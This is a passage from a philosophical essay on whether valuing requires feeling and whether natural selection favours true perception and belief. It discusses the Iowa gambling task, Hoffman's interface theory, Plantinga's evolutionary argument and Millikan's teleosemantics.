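Solms and colleagues agree that passing such a test is not enough, since a faulty sensor could let a creature without experience pass it. They would look at the mechanism instead. But people who disagree about whether regulation can occur without experience will also disagree about what the mechanism shows.

The claim that valuing requires feeling can therefore mean either that valuing requires signals that function as feelings do, or that it requires felt experience. The first claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open the possibility that a machine with no experience could value things. Even writers who base their accounts of consciousness on the body disagree about whether a machine with such signals could also have experience. Solms thinks it could if it had needs of the right kind, while Anil Seth, another neuroscientist, favours tying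 consciousness to biology.

### The Iowa gambling task

The hunger striker poses a problem for anyone who explains valuing by feeling, because her hunger feels bad and eating would feel good. Damasio's work suggests an answer. He proposed that people learn to associate emotions with the outcomes they imagine, so that imagining an outcome can warn them away from an option or draw them toward it. He used the term *somatic markers* for the bodily reactions, or the brain's representations of them, that mark an option as good or bad. The striker may feel worse when she imagines giving in than when she imagines another day without food.

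Damasio developed the hypothesis to explain a puzzle about patients with damage to the front of the brain. One of them, known as E.V.R., had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of that region. His memory and general intelligence were intact, and he could solve social problems and ethical dilemmas when someone described them to him. But he kept making decisions against his own interests and did not learn from his mistakes.

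Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, reproduced the problem with a card game, now known as the Iowa gambling task. Each player starts with a $2,000 loan of play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Each card in decks A and B pays $100, and each card in C and D pays $50, but some cards also carry a penalty. Ten cards from A or B earn $1,000 and cost $1,250, a net loss of $250. Ten cards from C or D earn $500 and cost $250, a net gain of $250. Players don't know the payoffs or penalties in advance, or how long the game will last.

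The 44 healthy players tried all the decks, returned for a while to the ones that paid $100, and then increasingly chose the better ones. Six patients with damage like E.V.R.'s took more cards from the bad decks. Nine people with damage in other parts of the brain played as well as the healthy group, so brain damage in general did not explain the difference. E.V.R. did no better when Bechara and colleagues retested him, the last time six months later.

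The Iowa team then measured small changes in sweating during the game. *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997) reported that healthy players began to choose well, and to sweat more ahead of risky choices, before they knew which strategy was best. The patients never developed this sweating response, and some kept choosing from the bad decks even after working out which ones they were.

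Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted that the healthy players had known so little about the game. The Iowa team had asked them open questions, such as what they knew about the game. Maia and McClelland gave 20 students a detailed questionnaire at the same points in the game, asking them to rate each deck and estimate its wins and losses. The students reported a good strategy more reliably than they followed one. When they chose well, they could nearly always report knowledge that would have justified the choice, so an unconscious signal was not needed to explain it.

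The sweating could also have been a response to how much the payoffs varied. In the original game, the bad decks had the most variable payoffs. When other researchers changed the game so that the good decks varied most, players sweated more before choosing the good ones.

Maia and McClelland also offered a different explanation of the patients' choices. The $100 decks look better at first, and one of them has no penalty until a loss of $1,250 near the end of its first ten cards, so a person has to abandon a preference that has been paying off to play well. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people. Maia and McClelland (2005) pointed out that a lack of somatic markers should have caused the patients trouble with the rearranged cards as well.

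Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005) that the hypothesis had never depended on how much the players knew. Its main claim was that emotional signals help people act on what they know, which would explain why some patients identified the bad decks and still chose them. They added that abandoning an old preference may require an emotional signal to stop. Maia and McClelland answered that a direct pathway within the brain could guide the change without any signal from the body. They claimed only that none of the evidence required the hypothesis, not that they had disproved it.

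Healthy players may not be a very good standard of foresight. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, found that the students who answered the detailed questionnaire took on average about 64 of their 100 cards from the good decks, about 22 from deck B and 14.5 from deck A. Decks A and B lose the same amount of money overall, but deck B wins on nine cards out of ten. Frequent wins seem to have attracted the students, whatever they knew or felt about the long run.

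The experiments provide good evidence that ventromedial damage can impair the way people use past losses in making choices. They provide much weaker evidence that the impairment comes from a missing bodily signal, and very little evidence about felt experience, because sweating is not a feeling and the Iowa team holds that somatic markers can work unconsciously. If an unconscious marker can steer a choice, at least that part of choosing does not require experience. The patients also still valued things. After a large loss, they avoided the deck for a few turns, as healthy players did. Bechara and colleagues mention tasks in which patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people.

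### Philosophical Vulcans

Feeling may not be necessary for valuing, even if it guides most human choices. In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers describes what he calls a philosophical Vulcan, after the unemotional people in *Star Trek*. This being is conscious and can see, hear and think, but it never feels pleasure, pain or any other positive or negative feeling. It can still have goals, including intellectual and moral ones. Chalmers uses the example mainly to discuss moral standing, arguing that it would be wrong to kill such a being even though it cannot suffer. The example is also relevant to whether valuing requires feeling.

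Suppose a Vulcan astronomer predicts when a comet will return, and it is late. She checks her calculations, finds no mistake, and spends ten years building a better telescope because she thinks it is worth finding out why. She feels no disappointment when the comet doesn't appear on time and no pleasure when she learns the reason. Yet she appears to value the answer for its own sake.

Someone who thinks valuing requires feeling could say that nothing would move the astronomer to build the telescope. She might judge the question worth answering and then do nothing, much as some of the Iowa patients identified the bad decks but did not act on what they knew. The comparison is weak because those patients still acted, and they still reacted to losses. People also do many things without noticing any pleasure or displeasure, such as correcting a date in somebody else's manuscript. A defender of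 the view can reply that such habits depend on earlier feelings, or on feelings too faint to notice. That may well be true of people, but it is not obvious why it would have to be true of the astronomer.

A better reply is that readers who find her convincing have unknowingly given her feelings, because they imagine her slightly bothered by the unanswered question. Without even that, her ten years of work might look like a program running to its end. In *Sentientism, Motivation, and Philosophical Vulcans* (2023), the philosopher Luke Roelofs suggests that a capacity for pleasure and suffering is probably too narrow a requirement for moral standing, and that mere consciousness is too broad. Roelofs instead requires consciousness that presents its subject with reasons for action. On this view, the astronomer could be aware of the comet's lateness as a reason to look again, and this awareness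 could move her without being pleasant or unpleasant.

The defender might say that being moved in this way is already a kind of feeling. If "feeling" includes every conscious inclination to act, then conscious valuing requires feeling almost by definition. But that claim no longer connects valuing with pleasure and pain, or with the bodily needs that Damasio and Solms began with.

Solms objects more directly, because he doubts that Vulcans are possible. He and his colleagues assume that feeling evolved first and that perception and thought can be conscious only because feeling is conscious. On that assumption, a being without feelings would not be conscious of the comet or of anything else. This is a claim about the nature of consciousness, so the fact that people can imagine a Vulcan does not refute it. But the claim needs evidence, and evidence about how brains produce consciousness would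 directly support only the conclusion that no creature with a brain like ours could be a Vulcan. Solms and his colleagues call some of their philosophical assumptions controversial.

If Vulcans are possible, it is most natural to say that the astronomer values the truth about the comet, and that things go badly for her when her work is ruined, although it doesn't hurt. If so, valuing does not require valence. But she is conscious by stipulation, so her case doesn't support the idea that a system could value something without being conscious at all. Someone could accept that she cares about the comet and still deny that Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents care about their set points.

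## When survival rewards accuracy and when it rewards error

Survival needs and feelings might explain why an antelope wants water, but they would lead it towards the truth only if being right helped it drink. Being right usually seems to help, and biologists can calculate how much accurate information helps a population grow. Yet some cognitive scientists argue that natural selection favours perceptions that hide the truth, and the philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued that anyone who thinks evolution happened without a designer should not trust their own mind.

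### What information is worth to a population

Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely in a valley and follow no pattern. A plant there has two types of seed. In a wet year, each wet-type seed leaves four descendants and each dry-type seed dies. In a dry year, the reverse happens. If every seed were the wet type, the population would quadruple each wet year and die out in the first dry one. Without a forecast, the population does best with equal numbers of both types, a strategy biologists call *bet-hedging*. Half the seeds then succeed each year, and the population doubles.

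With a perfect forecast, every seed could become the right type, and the population would quadruple each year. Such a forecast carries one *bit* of information, the amount needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose instead that a chemical in the soil forecasts the year correctly only 80 per cent of the time, and that all the seeds respond to the same chemical. If they all relied on it completely, the first wrong forecast would kill them all. The population does best if 80 per cent of the seeds become the type that suits the forecast. It then multiplies by 3.2 when the forecast is right and shrinks to 0.8 of its size when the forecast is wrong. Over many years, it grows by a factor of about 2.43 a year, which is 21 per cent more than without a forecast.

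The forecast's *mutual information* with the weather, meaning the average amount by which it reduces uncertainty about the weather, is about 0.28 bits. The gain in growth, measured in doublings, is also about 0.28. The biologists Matina Donaldson-Matasci, Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann showed that a signal shared by a whole population can add at most its mutual information to the long-run growth rate.

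Real organisms rarely all receive the same forecast. Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2019), in *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells*, studied cells that each take their own reading of the environment. In the valley, each seed would have its own sensor, which is right 80 per cent of the time and errs independently of the others. Every seed can follow its sensor without endangering the population, because about 80 per cent of the sensors will be right whatever the weather. The population multiplies by 3.2 every year, 60 per cent more than without sensors. Each sensor still carries only 0.28 bits of information, but the gain in growth is 0.68 bits.

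Kobayashi and Sughiyama attribute the extra gain to selection. Individuals that happen to read the environment correctly multiply, while those that misread it leave few descendants or none. They prove that, on average, individual sensing does at least as well as an equally accurate shared signal, although a shared signal can do better by luck over a particular run of years. Their model leaves out crowding, which would slow the growth of any real population, but it shows that a population's gain from information can exceed the amount of information any one member has.

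Chatterjee, Nieto and colleagues (2025), in *Information and fitness in two-state systems*, relate information to growth in a population whose members can take either of two forms, in an environment that switches between two states. In the symmetric version of their model, each environment prevails half the time, and each form makes up half the population on average. Let P be the probability of finding environment 1 together with the form that suits it. The mutual information between form and environment, in bits, is

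I = 1 + (1 − 2P) log₂(1 − 2P) + 2P log₂(2P)

and the share of the attainable gain in growth that the population achieves is 4P − 1. If form and environment are unrelated, P is 0.25. If they always match, it is 0.5.

| P | How often form and environment match | Information (bits) | Share of attainable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.30 | 60% | 0.03 | 20% |
| 0.40 | 80% | 0.28 | 60% |
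| 0.45 | 90% | 0.53 | 80% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 1 | 100% |

The first fifth of the gain takes 0.03 bits, while the last fifth takes 0.47. If collecting information uses up resources, selection may stop well short of perfect accuracy. *The evolution of lossy compression* (2015) treats fitness as depending on both the rate of error and the resources used in processing. On that account, when an environment becomes more complex faster than evolution finds more efficient ways to process information, perception should stop improving at the boundary between high and low fidelity.

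A population can also match its environment without any member sensing anything. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that when the environment changes slowly, the better-suited form has time to outbreed the other. A biologist who counted the two forms could then work out which environment prevailed, but no single organism would have that information. Mutual information measures correlation, which can exist without belief or even perception.

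### Hoffman and Prakash's theorem

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks that animals, including people, do not see the world as it is. He compares perception to a computer desktop, where a blue rectangular icon helps the user open a file although the file is neither blue nor rectangular. On his *interface theory of perception*, the objects people see are icons of this sort, which guide action but need not resemble whatever is really there.

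Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, support the theory with a theorem. (Hoffman is one of the group.) In their model, an animal receives a signal from each of several foods or territories and has to choose one. It knows how common each state of the world is, how likely each state is to produce each signal, and how much fitness each state would bring. The theorem compares two ways of choosing:

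- **Truth:** The animal works out which state most probably caused each signal. It then chooses the signal whose most probable cause has the highest payoff.
- **Fitness-only:** The animal works out the average payoff behind each signal, giving more weight to more probable states. It then chooses the signal with the highest average.

One example has three foods, worth 20, 4 and 3 units of fitness, and two signals, such as smells. The table gives the probability that each signal comes from each food.

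| | Food worth 20 | Food worth 4 | Food worth 3 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First smell | 1/13 | 9/13 | 3/13 | 5 |
| Second smell | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 6.6 |

The first smell most likely comes from the food worth 4, and the second from the food worth 3. Truth therefore chooses the first smell and gets 5 on average. Fitness-only chooses the second and gets 6.6 on average, because it accounts for the one-in-five chance of finding the best food.

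Fitness-only cannot do worse than Truth on its first choice, because by definition it chooses the highest average payoff. Prakash and colleagues estimate that, for an animal with *n* possible sensory states, the chance that Fitness-only does strictly better and drives Truth to extinction is at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1) across all possible payoffs and prior probabilities. This minimum is a third for four sensory states and 98 per cent for 101, and it approaches certainty as the number of states grows. They add that the result still holds if payoffs change over time, since both strategies face the same payoffs at any moment.

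The estimate treats the two strategies' preferred choices as unrelated, which is reasonable if payoffs vary randomly from one state of the world to the next. Real payoffs seldom do. Two pools with nearly the same amount of water are usually worth about the same to a thirsty antelope. When payoffs vary smoothly, the payoff of the most probable state is often close to the average, so the two strategies will often agree. Richer perception should make them agree more, because each signal then leaves fewer possible states.

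"Truth" is also a misleading name for the losing strategy. Suppose a doctor thinks that a lump is probably harmless but has a one-in-five chance of being cancer. If she orders a biopsy, she is acting on her full belief about the lump, including the one-in-five chance, and not putting usefulness ahead of truth. Fitness-only also relies on accurate probabilities about the world, and it could choose badly if they were wrong. The theorem shows that an animal does better by using all of those probabilities than by acting only on the most likely possibility, not that it does well with false information.

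Prakash and colleagues reply that they had to describe both strategies as making inferences about the objective world so that the two could compete on equal terms, and that they regard this picture of perception as misguided. But if the picture is wrong, the theorem does not describe how real animals choose, and the case for the interface theory has to rest on something else.

Part of that case concerns which perceptions would evolve in the first place. The theorem cannot settle this because it gives both strategies the same senses. Hoffman's group points out that more of a good thing is not always better, since an animal that needs water can also drown in it. The same is true of any need with a set point, like those in Keramati and Gutkin's model. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates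 the idea with a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If the frog can register only a few levels of salt, it does better to see very fresh and very salty pools as alike, because both would kill its eggs. In simulations by Hoffman and others, agents with perceptions of this kind drove out agents whose perceptions followed the real order of the quantities.

Even so, the frog's perception accurately distinguishes the pool where its eggs would hatch from the one where they would die. But the frog has no separate record of how salty each pool is, only of what the salt would do to its eggs.

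### Which distinctions an animal needs

Leaving information out is different from getting it wrong. Suppose that berries are red or green and large or small, in equal numbers, and that only the red ones are poisonous. A bird that sees colour but not size has one bit of information about each berry and never misjudges whether it is poisonous. Another bird can tell large red berries from large green ones, but all small berries look alike to it. It has two bits about each large berry and one about each small one, or 1.5 bits on average, but it is right only 75 per cent of the time because it has to guess whether small berries are poisonous. Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) give the same example with binary numbers instead of berries in *When Does Less Information Pay?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

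The first bird does better because it has the relevant information. Having less information in total doesn't help it, since a bird that could also see size could ignore it and do just as well. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues compared every way of sorting the four states into categories, on three tasks. In 135 comparisons, one way of sorting kept all the distinctions of another and added more. The finer one allowed a higher payoff in 90 of these comparisons and an equal payoff in the other 45. I. J. Good proved a related result about evidence that takes no resources to obtain. If making extra distinctions does take resources, however, a useless one lowers the bird's net payoff, and even a useful one may use more than it gains.

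Which distinctions are useful to an animal depends on what it is trying to do, and most animals use the same senses for many purposes. Berke and colleagues suppose that the frog, besides laying eggs, eats larvae that live in fresh water. If very fresh and very salty pools look alike to the frog, it can find good places to lay eggs but not to eat. A frog that saw how salty each pool was could find both.

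Berke and colleagues tested the idea with simulated agents that chose among 11 amounts of a resource but saw each amount only as red or green. They called an agent's perception veridical if it preserved the order of the amounts, for instance by showing the five smallest as red and the rest as green. A non-veridical perception might show the middle amounts as green and both extremes as red. Each task gave the 11 amounts different payoffs. Agents always knew which task they were doing but could not change how they saw the amounts to suit it. More successful agents left more offspring, with occasional mutations, for 1,500 generations. The team ran 1,000 simulations for each number of tasks.

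| Number of possible tasks | Simulations in which a veridical perception became the most common |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

A defender of the interface theory could reply that perceptions might change with goals, so that a pool looks different to a hungry frog than to one about to lay eggs. Berke and colleagues answer that human vision does not seem to work that way. Two lines of equal length can look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists disagree about how much goals and beliefs can alter perception, and say their conclusion depends on the effect being small.

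The simulations suggest only that accurate perception is most useful to creatures with many changeable goals. An agent that sees 11 amounts as two colours knows very little about the world, even if the colours are in the right order. The payoffs also came from smooth curves, so neighbouring amounts tended to have similar payoffs, which gave the order of the amounts a practical importance it would not otherwise have had. Giving an agent five tasks made little difference. People may well have hundreds of uses for their perceptions, since even a branch can be firewood, a weapon, a splint or a walking stick, but many animals have far fewer.

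The philosopher Manolo Martínez replied differently in 2019, using the case of information that is useful only in combination. Suppose that red berries are safe in spring and poisonous in autumn, while green ones are the reverse. A bird that knows only the colour or only the season has to guess. Since neither fact alone determines whether a berry is safe, the bird cannot replace "red" with "good" or "bad". It has to register colour and season as they are and then combine them.

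Controlling movement may require still more accuracy. Worden (2024), in *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, points out that the animals in Prakash's model make one simple choice, which territory to take. An insect landing on an uneven surface has to make a long series of precise adjustments that depend on where things are. Worden argues that a simple choice can rely on a shortcut, but movement needs an internal model that preserves the real geometry of space. His argument is plausible, though some of his evidence that animals' models are close to the best possible is informal observation.

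Male jewel beetles use one of these short cuts. They sometimes try to mate with beer bottles, which are brown and shiny like the females. Treating brown, shiny objects as females is unreliable near a rubbish heap, but Worden observes that the rule could persist if bottles were rare enough in the wild. A beetle that mistakes a bottle for a female must still walk up to the bottle and climb it, which it does competently.

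Hoffman would say that none of this shows that space or beetles exist apart from perception. One objector quoted in *Objects of consciousness* argues that perceiving the truth improves fitness when a hungry tiger charges. Hoffman and Prakash hold that something real causes people to see a large predator, but that it almost certainly doesn't resemble one. Even if that is right, seeing a tiger protects people only if they tend to see one when the danger is there and not otherwise. The two sides therefore disagree about whether perceptions resemble their causes, but both need perceptions to be reliable guides to what will happen next.

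### Caution and useful falsehoods

Survival can also reward behaviour that is usually unnecessary. An antelope hears a rustle that may be a lion. If it runs and there is no lion, it wastes energy and grazing time, a loss of 1. If it stays and there is a lion, the loss is 99. Let *p* be the probability of a lion. The average loss is 99*p* from staying and 1 − *p* from running, so the antelope should run whenever *p* is greater than 0.01.

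If the probability that a lion caused a rustle is 0.02, lions will cause about two of every 100 rustles. Over 100 rustles, antelopes that always run lose 98 units to false alarms, while those that never run lose 198 to lions. Selection favours running, although 98 of the 100 flights are needless. Psychologists call this trade-off between two kinds of mistake *error management*.

Selection need not favour animals that believe in lions that are not there, as Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson have pointed out. An antelope that correctly puts the probability of a lion at 2 per cent should also run, just as a person can insure a house without expecting it to burn down. Exaggeration could even do harm, since an antelope that doubled a true probability of 0.6 per cent would run when it should have gone on grazing. Exaggeration helps only if something stops the animal from acting correctly on an accurate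 estimate, for instance if its nervous system triggers flight only when a lion seems more likely than not.

A commenter on Leiter Reports (2019), a philosophy blog, mentions a similar case from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. A prey animal registers a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, and survives because it flees sooner. An animal that saw the distance correctly and fled at 30 feet would be just as safe. If both animals used the same sense of distance to jump across a stream, the accurate one would do better, because the other would tend to jump short. The commenter adds that Adrienne Prettyman has described inaccuracies in human spatial vision that help people tell things apart. Some distortions may therefore do more good than harm, but cautious behaviour alone is poor evidence of a distortion.

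In 2009, McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett looked for false beliefs that selection had favoured in their own right. They excluded delusions, which result from a breakdown; ordinary mistakes, which result from limited information; and cautious policies like the antelope's, which need no false belief. Of the candidates they examined, only *positive illusions* remained, the mildly inflated views that many people have of their own abilities and prospects.

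Positive illusions are better candidates for errors that survival rewards, because a policy for how to act may not be able to replace them. A patient who knows that her chances are poor can decide to keep up her exercises, but she can't decide not to feel discouraged. If optimism helps her by keeping her spirits up, or by persuading other people to help her, the belief itself produces the benefit. The illusion also has to stay mild, because a man who slightly overrates his strength may persevere and succeed, while one who greatly overrates it is likely to get hurt.

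In some models, misrepresentation helps a whole group. In *Evolving useful delusions*, Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (2014) simulated agents playing a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Each player in this game does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Each agent inherited a view of the payoffs and chose the best option according to that view, while the real payoffs determined which agents reproduced. When cooperating gave a neighbour about 4.3 times what the cooperator gave up, most agents evolved a view on which cooperating was the only sensible choice, and none saw the game correctly. When the ratio was only about 2.1, most saw it correctly.

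The friendlier agents cooperated more and did better as a group, but the simulation does not show that they needed a false belief to do so. An agent that saw the real payoffs and cared about its neighbours could have made the same choices. Kaznatcheev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's view of the game could represent an emotional bias, such as a dislike of inequality, instead of a misperception. The agents could not evolve kindness separately from a false view of the payoffs, so the model cannot show which one evolution would produce.

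### Plantinga's argument

In 1993 Plantinga used the gap between useful behaviour and true belief to argue against *naturalism*, which he defines as the view that there is no God or anything like God. Natural selection acts on what animals do. *Fusions of Consciousness* quotes the philosopher Patricia Churchland's view that a brain's main job is to move the parts of the body where they need to be for the organism to survive. Plantinga asks why a brain that does this well should also produce true beliefs. His argument has four steps.

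1. If naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that human faculties are reliable is low, or nobody can tell what it is.
2. Anyone who accepts naturalism and evolution, and sees this, has a reason to doubt that their own faculties are reliable.
3. That is a reason to doubt everything those faculties produce, including the belief in naturalism and evolution.
4. So nobody who understands the argument can rationally believe both.

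Plantinga calls a faculty reliable, roughly, if it produces mostly true beliefs, and not by luck. A thermometer stuck at 72 degrees is unreliable even in a room that happens to be at 72. He does not conclude that naturalism is false or that evolution did not happen. He thinks a believer in God can accept evolution, because God would presumably want people to be able to know things.

The first step needs the most support. Plantinga considers two possibilities under which selection could not favour true beliefs over false ones. Beliefs might have no effect on behaviour, or they might affect it only as events in the brain, regardless of their content, as a shout might start an avalanche whatever the words mean. Even if the content of beliefs does affect behaviour, false beliefs could still be useful. Plantinga imagines a prehistoric man called Paul who runs away from a tiger. Perhaps Paul wants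 to be eaten but doubts that this tiger will eat him, so he runs off to look for a better prospect. Or perhaps he wants to pet the tiger and thinks that running away is the way to do it. In both cases he survives by acting on a false belief.

Paul's odd beliefs save him from one tiger, but they would cause trouble elsewhere. A man who runs from whatever he wants to pet would never get near a dog, and a man who wants to be eaten would probably not hide from a tiger that seemed keen to eat him. As in Berke's simulations, a false representation can serve one purpose well, but serving many is much harder. A defender could instead give Paul a single pervasive error, such as the belief that every tiger is a witch in disguise. His belief that the witch in front of him is dangerous would then be false, strictly speaking, but it would still contain the truth that the thing in front of him is dangerous.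 Stephen Stich raises a different challenge by asking why anybody should want true beliefs if others would serve as well.

Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober replied to Plantinga in 1998 that selection can act only on variants that actually arise. To show that reliable faculties are improbable, Plantinga would have to show that brains which produced useful falsehoods were available for selection to favour, and imagining one such brain is not enough. Fitelson and Sober also objected to asking whether "the great bulk" of human beliefs are true, because people are more reliable about some subjects than others. Jerry Fodor argued that there is a plausible history in which selection favoured human minds because they mostly produced true beliefs that were useful.

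Plantinga could accept these points about content and still say that naturalists have no right to assume that content affects behavior. If a belief is just an event in the brain, he argues, it is hard to see how its content could influence what the body does. This is a real problem for naturalists, but it concerns the relation between mind and brain, and evolution adds little to it. Evan Fales answers that a brain state represents heat only because heat tends to cause it, so its content cannot vary freely while the brain's workings stay the same.

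Naturalists may also cite evidence that human faculties work, such as the fact that people build bridges that stand and predict eclipses to the minute. Richard Otte objects that Plantinga ignores such evidence in his argument. Plantinga replies that a person who already has reason to doubt her faculties cannot restore her trust by using them, since that would allow anyone to dismiss any doubt. Fitelson and Sober answer that theists are in the same position. A person who trusts her mind because God would not deceive her has used that mind to conclude that God exists and is truthful, and nobody can refute a doubt about all human faculties without relying on some of them.

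Hoffman's interface theory raises a similar difficulty. Biologists learned about natural selection by looking at fossils and finches, and on his view these are icons that conceal reality. *Fusions of Consciousness* appeals instead to the mathematics of evolution, which can be stated without reference to fossils or finches. But mathematics alone cannot establish that anything evolved, or that the organisms in a model resemble real ones. If perception is too misleading to support those claims, it cannot support the interface theory either.

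Plantinga's doubt has more force for some beliefs than for others. Early humans who misjudged distances or overlooked predators would have left fewer descendants, but it is hard to see how a correct opinion about the existence of God would have helped anyone escape a predator. Charles Darwin raised a similar worry in a letter of 1881, when he wondered whether anyone should trust the convictions of a mind that had developed from the minds of lower animals, though he seems to have meant convictions about questions that science cannot answer. Naturalism is a belief about such a question. Its defenders cannot say that selection equipped people to recognise its truth, only that people can extend abilities that evolved for more immediate problems by measuring things, checking one another's reasoning and giving up ideas that fail. People discovered in this way that the Earth moves, although they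 cannot sense its motion and their ancestors had no need to know about it.

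## How truth becomes the standard for belief

A seed that responds to a chemical in the soil carries information about the weather, but it doesn't believe that the year will be wet. One difference is that a belief can be false and still be about the same thing. Fred Dretske, a philosopher who tried to explain thought in terms of information, gave the example of a doorbell whose ringing *indicates* a visitor because it rings only when somebody is at the door. If squirrels start to ring it, the ringing no longer indicates a visitor, but the bell hasn't made a mistake.

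Explaining what thoughts are about by what causes them leads to the same trouble. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing along a street and mistakes it for a cat. If a mental state represented whatever caused it, this thought would represent cats or crumpled paper, and the person would have made no mistake. A theory of belief has to explain why the thought was about a cat even though paper caused it.

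### Millikan's account

Millikan bases her explanation on what such states are for. Philosophers call theories like hers *teleosemantics*, because they derive what a state represents from selected functions. One of her examples is the beaver that slaps the water with its tail when it senses danger. Her account has four steps.

1. A *producer* makes the representation. One beaver slaps the water.
2. A *consumer* acts on it. Other beavers hear the slap and dive.
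3. The action does its job only if the world is a certain way. Diving protected ancestral beavers only when there was danger, which is why beavers still dive when they hear a slap.
4. The representation represents that condition. The slap represents danger, so a slap is false if there is no danger.

The producer and the consumer can also be parts of one animal. When something small and dark moves past a frog, the frog's visual system produces a state, and its prey-catching system responds by shooting out the tongue. The prey-catching system is for feeding the frog, and it fed ancestral frogs only when there was food where the tongue landed. Millikan concludes that the state represents food at that spot. If an experimenter rolls a dark pellet past the frog, the frog snaps at it and gets no food, so the state is false.

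A mismatch with the world is therefore a malfunction, even if nothing in the frog is broken. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) points out that devices sometimes work in conditions that are not normal for performing their functions. Healthy lungs fail under water for this reason. The normal conditions are those in which ancestral systems had the effect that selection favoured, however rare those conditions were. A sign can therefore have a standard of truth even if it is false most of the time. If 49 out of 50 of a beaver's tail slaps were false alarms, a slap would still represent danger.

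### What the frog represents

Philosophers disagree about whether the frog with the pellet has misrepresented anything. Neander thinks its visual state represents something small, dark and moving, because that is what the visual system responds to. Selection could not have favoured frogs for seeing whether a thing was nutritious, since no frog could see that. On her view the frog represents the pellet correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. Frogs can still get things wrong, as when those with damage to the thalamus, a region deep in the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

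Fodor argued that natural selection cannot settle whether a frog snaps at flies or at small, dark, moving things. If all such things near ancestral frogs were flies, snapping at them was just as useful as snapping at flies. The usual reply is that selection favours a trait only for the effects that made it useful, which is why the heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a sound. But this doesn't decide between food and small dark things, because both played a part in getting the frog fed. Neander illustrates the problem with a gene that changes an antelope's haemoglobin. The antelope takes up more oxygen, so it can move to higher ground, where it finds richer pasture. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects, so any of them could be its function.

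Millikan's answer, that the frog's visual state represents food, also has a problem. Catching a fly does a frog no good if the fly is diseased or a crow is nearby, so the state might seem to represent a healthy fly with no crow nearby. Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of producing such a specific state only if something reaching the frog's eyes carried information about the fly's health and nearby crows, and nothing does. But if most flies are healthy, a small dark shape is nearly as good a sign of healthy food as of food.

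The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to make a more general objection. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation enabled some of them to detect red. Those kimu enjoy red so much that they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, which is the only reason the mutation spread. Millikan's theory implies that the state that red causes in a kimu represents the absence of snorf. Pietroski objects that living kimu may never have met a snorf, and would eagerly join a crowd of them if somebody planted a red flag there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Millikan accepts the implication. She argues that a state need not represent what causes it, because otherwise a tortoise could never represent anything as food, since it can't see that a thing is nutritious.

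Her reply may be right about representation, but it would be strange to say that the kimu *care* about avoiding snorf. They seem to care about red, as the warbler cares about feeding whatever is in its nest. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of the many proposed solutions to the frog problem is convincing, and proposes a new one. The philosopher David Papineau once doubted that simple animals had definite representations at all.

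The content of human beliefs may be easier to determine because those beliefs serve so many desires. Papineau starts with the desires. If a desire for food, whose function is to get food, combines with a belief to send somebody to the fridge, the belief is true if there is food in the fridge, because that would make the trip succeed. The trip also depends on other beliefs, such as one about where the fridge is, so Papineau proposes working out what a given belief contributes by comparing the different sets of beliefs in which it occurs.

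Beliefs about things that made no difference to anyone's ancestors, such as quarks, are harder to explain. Millikan compares them to an octopus's camouflage. The mechanism that colours the octopus's skin has the function of matching its surroundings, so when the octopus settles on a seabed unlike any its ancestors saw, the new pattern has the function of matching *that* seabed. A mechanism for learning could give new beliefs new functions in a similar way. This is promising, but nobody has yet worked out in detail how such a mechanism leads to thoughts about quarks or democracy.

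### Whether belief aims at truth

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams wrote that belief aims at truth. He meant that people assess beliefs as true or false, that believing something is believing it to be true, and that saying "I believe it is raining" is a qualified way of claiming that it is. He thought this helped to explain why people cannot believe things at will, even though they can assume them for the sake of argument.

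David Velleman made the slogan more precise. On his view, to believe something is to accept it with the aim of accepting it only if it is true. Sometimes the person has this aim, as when a juror weighs conflicting testimony. At other times it belongs to systems in the brain that natural selection or education has shaped to keep beliefs accurate, whether or not the person intends this.

Bird (2019) argues that beliefs have standards of correctness because the systems that produce them have a function. He takes the aim of belief to be knowledge, which is more demanding than truth because a damaged system can produce a belief that is true by luck but isn't knowledge. On this biological account, the standards apply even if the believer does not want the truth.

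Others identify the aim of belief with the thinker's own purpose. The philosopher David Owens objects that this makes believing too much like guessing. A quiz contestant aims to guess correctly, but she can weigh that aim against others and decide when to stop thinking and answer. Belief doesn't seem to work like that. If someone offers her a fortune to believe that today is not sunny, she has a reason to try, but the money won't affect what she concludes when she looks out of the window. Some defenders reply that people do weigh the aim of belief against their other aims, but they still have to explain unwanted beliefs. A person who overhears how a film ends will usually believe it at once, though her purpose was to avoid finding out.

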